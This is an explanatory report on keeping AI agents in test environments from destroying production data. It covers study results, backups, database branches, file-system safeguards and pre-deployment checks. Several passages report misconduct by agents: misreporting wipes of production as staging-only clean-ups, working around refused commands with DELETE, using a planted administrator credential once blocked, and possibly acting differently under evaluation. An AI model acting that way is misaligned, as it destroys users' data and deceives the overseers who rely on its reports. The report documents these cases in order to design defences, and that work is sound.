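| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands written to slip past a blocklist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The staging clean-up was an ordinary deletion that the login had permission to make. A blocklist checks only the text of a command, and the same command would have been correct on staging, so a rule strict enough to block it on production would also have blocked the clean-up the user wanted.

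But the least-privilege login worked on both production and staging. Kaya and colleagues did not test a login restricted to staging, which would have blocked the command. Their result therefore shows the limits of restricting an agent's actions without also restricting which environments it can act in.

The blocklist's perfect score on mistakes that change many rows is less impressive because the same people wrote both the blocklist and the test mistakes in the same week. Least privilege has a similar advantage on structural changes, which it forbids by definition.

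### When every connection starts in production

Live agents given the two tasks that concerned only staging caused permanent loss in production on only one of the nine systems, Valkey. The agent wiped production on Valkey in 42 of 72 trials when it used the default login.

In 23 of the 42 trials, the agent ran `FLUSHDB`, which empties the current database, without first switching to staging. The researchers had put production in database 0, where every Valkey connection starts, and staging in database 1, and the agent's instructions explained this. In 18 other trials, the agent used `FLUSHALL`, which would have wiped production whichever database held it.

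A different layout would have prevented the 23 wipes, so they don't measure Valkey's quality. On the SQL systems, sessions did not start inside the production data, and a command that left out the area's name would have failed. Teams using Valkey can get similar protection by leaving database 0 empty. A least-privilege login without the two flush commands also worked, since no agent with such a login wiped production in these tasks.

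In a supplementary run on Redis, production and staging shared one database and differed only by a name prefix. The agent wiped production in 46 of 72 trials of the same two tasks.

The agents often left the mistake out of their reports. In at least twelve trials on Valkey, the agent emptied the production database but reported emptying only staging. In ten of the twelve, its command had not touched staging. One agent reported that the production database "was not affected". A user who believed this would have had no reason to look for a backup. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data before and after instead of relying on the agent to list what needs restoring.

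### What a narrower login prevented

Each system had 432 trials with each login, except SQLite, which has no restricted login. The table shows how many trials ended in permanent loss.

| System | Any canary lost, default login | Original records lost, default login | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | – |
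| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 13 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns differ because the shop kept a full backup copy of its orders table beside the original. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default login, the agent destroyed canaries only in this copy, so the shop lost its backup but kept its orders. Of these trials, 154 came from a task that told the agent to remove everything except five named tables. The copy was not one of the five, so the agent was following its instructions when it removed it. In the other 61, the user had asked the agent to free up disk space, and the copy was the easiest thing to remove.

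The researchers separated original records from the copy only after seeing the results, so the comparison is exploratory. It is still more useful than the registered measure, which counts losing a copy of the orders the same as losing the orders themselves.

Least privilege worked well where it removed the command that did the damage. Nearly all the losses on Valkey came from flushes, and most of the losses on Kafka came from deleting records or topics, the streams in which Kafka stores its data. On PostgreSQL, the restricted login could still use `DELETE`, which most applications need, and the number of losses did not change. About half of the PostgreSQL losses came from a trap, a support note that contained an instruction to delete every cancelled order.

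Some agents also used a different command when the database refused the first one. In the disk space task, the restricted login could not drop or empty a whole table, so the agent deleted rows from it with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

An agent blocked from making a change could also use a login with more permissions. The researchers had planted an administrator's credential in a production table. Agents with the restricted login used it in fewer than 1% of trials, mainly because they seldom came across it. In trials where they did see it, they used it about a quarter of the time, usually after the database had blocked a change they tried to make. The researchers therefore advise keeping credentials out of any table the agent can read.

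With the restricted login, success on routine tasks fell by at most nine percentage points. The login also blocks changes to a table's structure, including ones the user has asked for. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models failed most routine tasks even with the default login, so the study could not have detected a drop in success there.

The study gives no simple answer to its main question. With the default login, permanent loss ranged from 0% to 16% of trials across database systems and from 3% to 17% across the four main models. In the registered test, attempts at damage varied more between systems than between models, but that measure also counted deletions the user had requested. The difference largely disappears when the researchers exclude tasks that asked for changes.

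### What the database keeps by itself

Database systems group commands into transactions. The changes in a transaction become final only when the program commits it, and until then a rollback cancels them. One of the scripted mistakes tested this with three commands:

```
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE prod.orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL and SQLite treat dropping a table like any other change in a transaction, so a rollback restores it. MySQL and MariaDB commit the open transaction before they carry out a `DROP`, so a later rollback can't restore the table. Dropping a table was the only one of 21 comparable mistakes whose result differed among the four systems. None of them could undo a mistake after a commit without preparation.

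A tool can use transactions to limit the damage an agent can do. Suppose the rental firm's tool starts a transaction, runs the agent's deletion and counts the affected rows before committing. The firm has 600 test bookings, so the tool could roll back any deletion of more than 1,000 rows. That would stop the command that omits its condition and removes all 50,600 bookings, but not one that deletes 400 real bookings on the wrong system. The tool also has to control the commit, because an agent that can send `COMMIT` can make a mistaken deletion permanent.

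Two of the nine systems keep some data even after a table is deleted. One of them, Cassandra, takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, unless an administrator has switched this off. Restoring those snapshots could reverse the losses in 82 of the 83 Cassandra trials that lost data. In the remaining trial, the agent changed rows instead of deleting a table, and Cassandra takes no snapshot before row changes.

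ClickHouse keeps a dropped table recoverable for 480 seconds by default, unless the command specifies immediate removal. This protection does not cover emptied tables or deleted rows. In 33 of the 83 trials with data loss, the loss was permanent.

These recovery results are somewhat optimistic. The researchers added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results, and ran it within seconds of the mistake. Eight minutes is long enough for an automatic check to catch a mistake, but not for a person who is away at lunch. Railway's 48-hour delay covers most working days but can run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes the rental firm's volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed.

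A longer delay uses more storage and keeps personal data that the firm may have a duty to erase. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or finish the deletion early. Even then, a delay protects only against the actions it covers. A delay on deleting volumes does not help if an agent overwrites every customer's address, because overwriting data does not delete the volume.

### Backups under another login

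In the study's clearest result, 68 of 80 scripted mistakes on the four systems permanently destroyed canary records when no backup had been prepared, but none did when the minimum backup described in each system's documentation was in place.

The researchers had taken the backup just before the mistakes, and no customer had placed an order in between. The experiment therefore confirms that the documented methods work, but it does not show how much a business would lose. It may also overstate the damage on MySQL when there is no backup. MySQL normally logs every change, but the test software had emptied that log, so the researchers could not use it to recover the data.

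An administrator can restore a PostgreSQL or MySQL database to an earlier moment using a full copy and a log of later changes. Suppose the rental firm makes a full copy at two in the morning and an agent deletes the bookings at three in the afternoon. The administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to just before the deletion. SQLite has no such log, so restoring its copy would lose the whole day's work.

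If the firm notices only at five and replaces the live database with the restored one, it loses two hours of new bookings. It is safer to restore to a separate server and copy only the missing rows back into production. This also helps small firms that keep staging and production on the same server, because PostgreSQL's method restores everything on a server at once and would return both to the earlier time.

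Restoring a database can also leave part of the damage in place. One scripted mistake created a new administrator account. Restoring the backup removed the account on PostgreSQL but not on MySQL or MariaDB, because the backup there covered only the application's databases. After an incident on those two systems, somebody should check the list of accounts as well as the data.

A backup cannot be relied on to undo a mistaken change if the agent can delete it. Kaya and colleagues advise against keeping a backup in the same area of the database and under the same login that the agent uses. They point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the data was recovered through a layer that the agent could not reach. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent's command had deleted the automatic snapshots, but AWS's support staff held another one internally. A customer cannot rely on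 the provider having such a copy.

The rental firm could send its backups to storage in a separate cloud account. The live server would need a login that can add files there but not delete or overwrite them. Only a person would hold the login that can delete backups. This costs little more than the storage, and it also protects against an intruder or a careless administrator.

### Trying a change on a branch

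An agent can change a database branch without changing the original database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently and shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. Most products share data through copy-on-write. A new branch starts by pointing to the original's stored data. When somebody changes part of that data, the system stores a new version of that part and leaves the original alone. A branch of a very large database can therefore take up almost no extra space at first.

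In one example, an agent adds loyalty levels for customers. It creates a branch and adds a column there, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column. Tests show that nearly every customer is in the lowest level. The agent creates a third branch from the first, uses better thresholds and runs the tests again. This time they pass, so it merges the third branch into the main database and deletes the others.

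*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database with this feature, explains why the older methods suit agents poorly. Copying and restoring the whole database takes more resources as the database grows. Working in scratch tables leaves the agent to reconcile the results by hand and does not cover changes to the database's structure. Keeping an undo log in the application amounts to writing a second database inside the first.

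*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon, a company that offers PostgreSQL with branches, created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

Current products slow down or hit limits when an agent tries many possibilities. Ang and colleagues compared Neon with Dolt, which stores every version of the data in a tree. Neon read and wrote data at almost normal speed but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports a 1,000-step search in which Neon completed 3% because it limits the number of simultaneous branches, and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17% within two hours.

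The rental firm's agent would need perhaps three branches to test a renewal job, so these limits hardly matter to it. The branch's contents matter more, because a branch of production contains the same live data and keys as any other copy and needs the same preparation. A hurried programmer is more likely to skip that preparation because a branch takes so little time and space to create. The agent's login should work only on the branch, in case its connection string still points to the original.

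Merging the branch can also copy a mistake into the live database. Customers keep making bookings there while the agent works, so a merge has to combine both sets of changes. For a change to the database's structure, it is often simpler to discard the branch and have a person run the tested migration on production, so that none of the branch's data returns to the live system.

### Holding back changes to files

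Agents damage files as well as databases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack and made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

The reports describe many cases where command filters failed, for the same reason the database blocklists did. A rule against the deletion command `rm` does not stop a Python program from deleting the same file. A familiar command such as `make` can run a script that deletes anything.

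The researchers built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that controls what happens to the files instead of inspecting the commands. Its name refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs every command without asking. YoloFS does three things:

- **It holds back changes.** The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they were real, but YoloFS stores them separately. The original files change only when the user reviews the result and commits it. The agent cannot commit.
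- **It takes a snapshot after each command.** The agent receives a list of the files that the command changed, and can return to an earlier snapshot if the list looks wrong.
- **It asks before sensitive access.** By default, a program that tries to read a file in the user's home directory has to wait for the user's permission.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. When it used YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS was still holding them back, so the user could reject them.

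One of those three tasks could easily occur in a test environment. An installation script overwrote the project's `config.json` and `.env` files with production defaults, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". YoloFS would preserve the old files. But if the agent started the program before the user reviewed the changes, the program would read the new settings and might connect to the live database. YoloFS does not hold back changes that a program makes to a database on another server.

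The tests with YoloFS used one model. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to see. A user reviewing thousands of changed files may overlook the one that matters, as people do with permission prompts.

YoloFS did not hinder Claude Code on 112 routine file tasks. The agent succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and its questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The main obstacle is that YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it could not have helped the developer whose agent followed Windows junctions into a live project.

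### Effects that have already left

Rollbacks, backups, branches and YoloFS can all restore stored data, but none of them can recall an email, and a payment needs a separate refund. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents' tools, therefore rolls back local changes but delays, audits or compensates for outward effects such as these.

Compensation is a new action that makes up for an earlier one. If the renewal job charges 85 customers twice, the firm can refund 3,400 euros. However, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. A customer may have closed the card, or may already have paid an overdraft fee. If a false booking has sent the haulage company's driver across the country with an excavator, the company still loses the day's work after cancelling it.

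*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule permitting an action with outward effects should also name the action that compensates for it, but concedes that some actions have none. Even without the software, it would be useful for the rental firm to write down how to reverse the effects of each tool it gives its agent. Any tool with no reversal listed should require a person's approval or be left out of the test environment.

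Delaying an effect is better than undoing it, where the work allows it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between agents and their tools that holds messages and similar effects until the whole task is ready to commit. If the task fails, the layer discards the unsent effects. It compensates for reversible effects where it can, and it blocks irreversible ones until the commit. In tests with deliberate faults, it stopped irreversible actions from taking effect early, provided that somebody had classified them correctly. If a tool labelled "update booking" also notifies the haulage company, the layer would not hold back that notification.

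A simple version is an outgoing mail queue that waits ten minutes before sending. The delay gives someone time to stop 340 reminders, but only if they are watching the queue.

Few systems for agents can undo a mistaken change yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that an agent may repeat an irreversible action after a restart.

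Restoring a database can cause the same repetition. Suppose the rental firm sends its reminders at half past three and an administrator then restores the database to its state just before three. All 340 reminders are waiting in the queue again, and any renewals charged after that earlier point look unpaid. If the program starts normally, customers receive a second email and perhaps a second charge. Before anyone restarts the background jobs, the administrator has to compare the restored queue with the mail server's log and the payment provider's list, and mark as done any emails already sent and charges already made.

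## Testing whether the separation holds

The rental firm now has a separate staging server, a login that production should reject, a cleaned copy of the data and a backup in another account. Any of these could be faulty without anyone noticing. GitLab's regular backups were failing long before anyone needed one, and nobody at PocketOS knew how much their token allowed. Before an agent starts work, the person who signs off the environment should see each barrier block an attempt to cross it and see the backup restore real data.

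### What the guidance leaves out

No standard test exists yet. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) was still asking companies and researchers how they measure and improve the security of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the testing and deployment stage has fewer established technical practices than other stages in an agent's life.

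The available advice is sensible but general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends testing agents in a sandbox before production and evaluating them with different tools, models and access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends a test environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, but advises teams to weigh this realism against the risk of prematurely giving agents tools that affect the real world. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends a complete trial in staging, including a check of which files and records the agent changed and which outside services it called.

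The Australian guidance and IMDA's section on testing do not cover copied live data, and Huo and colleagues do not discuss where staging's data should come from. This is a serious gap, because the quickest way to mirror production is to copy the live database, along with its addresses, keys and scheduled jobs. IMDA's warning about real-world tools comes closest, but a team could follow it by limiting the agent's own tools and still miss a live webhook in the copied data. Rules on using live data in tests appear elsewhere, such as in NIST's security catalogue and the payment card standard, so whoever signs off the environment has to combine them with the advice on testing agents.

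### Five checks before the agent starts

The checks begin with attempts to reach production from staging. If staging can still reach a live system, running its scheduled jobs as a test could do real damage.

| Check | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| From the agent's own process, try to reach every live system | Every attempt fails, but the same attempts work from a machine that should have access |
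| Plant canary records and a test recipient, then run every scheduled job | The jobs do their work, and nothing leaves except to approved test services |
| Give each tool that could destroy data the address of a stand-in for production | The tool refuses, and the stand-in's data is unchanged |
| Restore the backup and time it | The data is complete, the business can tolerate the delay, and the agent's login cannot delete the backup |
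| List every copy of live data | Each copy has an owner and an expiry date, and a search finds no others |

After fixing a failure, the firm should start again from the top, since a fix may change a login or a network rule.

**Reaching production.** A person should start the agent's harness as usual and run an ordinary script inside it. A programmer's terminal may have different files, settings and network rules, so a test from there could give a different result. The script should try each credential the agent can read against each live system, including the database, the file storage, the payment provider and the hosting company's API. Each request should be harmless, such as `SELECT 1` on the database, in case it succeeds.

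If the script contains a misspelled address, every attempt will fail and production will look unreachable. Running the same script from a machine with legitimate access exposes this error. IMDA describes a similar comparison at the property company City Developments, where the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent that answers staff questions. The testers used seven user accounts and four areas of data. They asked the agent about areas an account was not allowed to see, and compared its answers with those it gave to authorised accounts.

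If the live server's log contains a rejected login from staging, the network let the attempt through and only the password protected the 50,000 bookings.

**Canary records and scheduled jobs.** This check needs two invented customers, because masking would remove the email address that its second part depends on. The programmer adds one after restoring the copy but before the preparation script runs, and puts an unusual word such as "quillfrost" in the name, the address, the notes and an attached file. After masking, a search for that word should find nothing in the database or its files. Any match shows a field that the script missed.

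After masking, the programmer adds the other customer, with a renewal due, a reminder waiting and an email address for an outside mailbox that the team can read. The programmer then runs every scheduled job, launching the weekly and monthly ones by hand. The preparation procedure already includes a run with the network closed, but this run takes place with the approved connections open because the agent will work under those conditions.

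An empty outside mailbox is weak evidence by itself, because the jobs may have crashed before sending anything. The reminder should also appear in the mailbox that catches staging's messages, and the renewal should appear in the payment provider's test mode. The firewall's log should list no other destinations.

Some failures produce no message. For example, if staging still takes its invoice numbers from production, the test recipient receives nothing unusual. The programmer should also check the live server's log for connections from staging, and run the jobs when nobody is issuing real invoices, comparing the live invoice counter before and after.

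**Wrong addresses.** Nobody should test a destructive tool on production. The firm can instead create a disposable server with invented bookings and give it the identity `production`. The tool needs a login that works on this server, because if the server rejected the login, the tool's own check would remain untested.

The test should include tools that sound harmless, since Prisma's `migrate diff` emptied several live databases. If a tool accepts two addresses, the programmer should try the stand-in's address in each position. The tool should also refuse to run when the stand-in has no identity. It should still work on staging, because a broken tool would pass the other checks by refusing everything.

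Afterwards, a program should compare every row in the stand-in with its earlier state. Checking only a few canary records would reveal a wiped table but could easily miss a smaller loss. With 10 canaries among 50,000 bookings, deleting 400 bookings at random would leave all 10 canaries intact about 92% of the time.

Some tools will have no check and will wipe the stand-in. The firm may still use such a tool if staging's login and network rules stop it from reaching production, but the sign-off should name the tool and those rules.

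**Restoring the backup.** Somebody other than the person who set up the backup should restore it from the written instructions, on a separate server with the background jobs stopped. The firm should record how long it would take before customers could book again and how old the newest recovered booking is. A four-hour restoration that loses ten minutes of bookings may be more acceptable than a one-hour restoration that loses a whole day of them. The trial should use the hardware the firm would have in an emergency, since GitLab's recovery took so long mainly because its staging disks were slow.

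Finally, the programmer should try to delete a disposable backup file with the agent's login. The storage provider should refuse.

The firm needs a register of every copy of its live data, including backups and the copies that agents make for themselves.

| Copy | What it holds | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database | 12,000 masked customers | The programmer testing renewals | 18 December |
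| `customers_backup_2`, made by an agent | The same masked customers | The same programmer | 18 December |
| Snapshot from a trial upgrade | Real customers and live keys | Nobody | No date |
| Nightly backups | Everything in production | The administrator | 30 days after each backup |

The snapshot fails this check. The firm has to give it an owner and a date, or delete it.

People forget copies, so the administrator should check the register against the hosting company's lists of databases, disks, snapshots and branches, and search laptops and shared folders for exported files. An automatic job should delete each copy on its expiry date, and somebody should confirm that it is gone. The register also helps when a customer asks the firm to erase their details, because it shows where else those details might be.

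### Testing the agent with a matched pair

These checks cover the environment. To test how the agent behaves near a hazard, the firm can give it the same task in two environments that differ only in that hazard, as Wang and colleagues did when they recreated the Replit deletion.

Suppose the task is to fix a fault in the renewal job. In both environments, the tests begin by recreating the bookings table. They connect to the stand-in for production in the hazardous environment and to a temporary database in the control. If the agent runs the tests in the hazardous environment without noticing where they connect, the stand-in loses its bookings.

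The pair itself needs testing before the agent sees it. The checks that Wang and colleagues applied to their replications suit a small firm too:

- A careless script that simply runs the tests should destroy the stand-in's bookings in the hazardous environment and cause no harm in the control.
- A careful script should cause no harm in either.
- A comparison of the files, tools and instructions should show only the intended difference.
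- The ordinary way of doing the task should lead to the hazard without an extra hint. A tool named `delete_prod_db`, for example, would give the test away.

If an agent never reaches a hazard, the test result looks misleadingly good. Wang and colleagues ran a cheap model with instructions to behave recklessly, to see whether it could reach the harm. This check flagged 44 of the 51 replications in which none of the five current models had caused harm at first, compared with 6 of the 55 in which the models had caused harm and a control was available. So when an agent does no harm, someone should read its command log to see whether it came near the hazard.

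The agent should run with the same model, harness, instructions and approval settings as in its real work. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment. A program then compares the stand-in's data before and after the run.

The agent's closing message is not evidence that the separation held. An agent that mistakes production for staging will probably report that it cleaned up staging. GPT-5.6-luna omitted or denied the harm in 18 of the 49 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so more often.

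A log of the agent's commands is better evidence but can still be incomplete. It might show a command that used `$DATABASE_URL` but not which database the variable pointed to. Huo and colleagues make a good case for keeping the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results, since many failures are visible only there. That record helps explain why data disappeared, but confirming that it did requires checking the database. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs and denying agents write access to those logs.

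### How much a clean result proves

If the agent does no harm in 15 runs, its true rate of harm could still be about 20%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a limited number of trials, gives this figure. At the 95% level, it includes every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. With no harm in *n* runs, the observed rate is zero, so the highest such *p* satisfies:

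*p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

*p = 3.84/(n + 3.84)*

| Runs without harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | Just under 1% |

The bound falls below 1% only with 381 or more runs. Very small tests can mislead badly. When Wang and colleagues repeated one replication 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, it caused harm in 12 runs. At that 40% rate, a three-run test would show no harm about one time in five.

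The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Kaya and colleagues found that repeated trials of the same task nearly always ended the same way, so a team learns less from 30 runs of one task than from one run each of 30 different tasks.

Even a rate of 1% is high for an agent that works every day. If each task carries a 1% chance of an accident and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 200 tasks is:

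*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

The chance of at least one accident in 200 tasks is about 87%. At one such task per working day, the firm would reach 200 in less than a year. If accidents tend to come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower, but the firm is more likely to have several.

To keep the chance of at least one accident in 200 tasks to 5%, the accident rate per task would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Demonstrating this with the same formula would take about 15,000 runs without harm.

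Running 15,000 tests with one hazard reveals little about the next one, and nobody can build a matched pair for a connection they have forgotten. These limits may be a bigger obstacle than money, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their whole set of replications on one model at between $0.54 and $47. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so even a large test could underestimate the risk in real work.

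Behavioural tests cannot replace a barrier. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) draws a similar distinction between isolation, which restricts what a program can do, and testing, which has to produce reliable measurements. If the live server rejects staging's login, an agent's attempts to delete data there do no damage, however many it makes. The server will keep rejecting that login until somebody changes a permission or a password, so one properly checked refusal is better evidence that the separation holds than hundreds of harmless agent runs.

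A matched pair is still useful for choosing between models or testing whether a warning in the agent's instructions works. If the agent destroys the stand-in even once, the firm should first check that a barrier would have stopped the same command on production, and then work on improving the instructions.

### When to repeat the checks

A refusal shows that a barrier worked on the day of the test. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a review. At least four kinds of change should trigger one for a test environment.

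| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or refreshed copy of live data | The attempts to reach production, with any credentials left in the copy, then the canary records and scheduled jobs, and the register |
| A new tool, or a new version of one | The wrong-address test, and the attempts to reach production if the tool brings its own connection or login |
| A new credential, or wider permissions for an old one | The attempts to reach production and to delete a backup |
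| A new model | The matched pair |

A new harness should be tested with both the matched pair and the attempts to reach production, because it may load different files and settings. A new model should also be tested, even if its developer describes it as safer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had, but it caused harm in other replications.

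Some protections fail without the firm noticing. A backup job can stop running, or a hosting company can change what a token allows. The script that tries to reach production is quick, so the firm can run it every night. The firm can also compare the register with the hosting company's lists once a week and rehearse a restoration every few months.

The firm should also decide beforehand which test results will lead it to revoke the agent's access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for withdrawing an agent as well as for releasing one. If the nightly script connects to production, it should disable the agent's logins and alert a person, who can restore the logins after finding out what changed.
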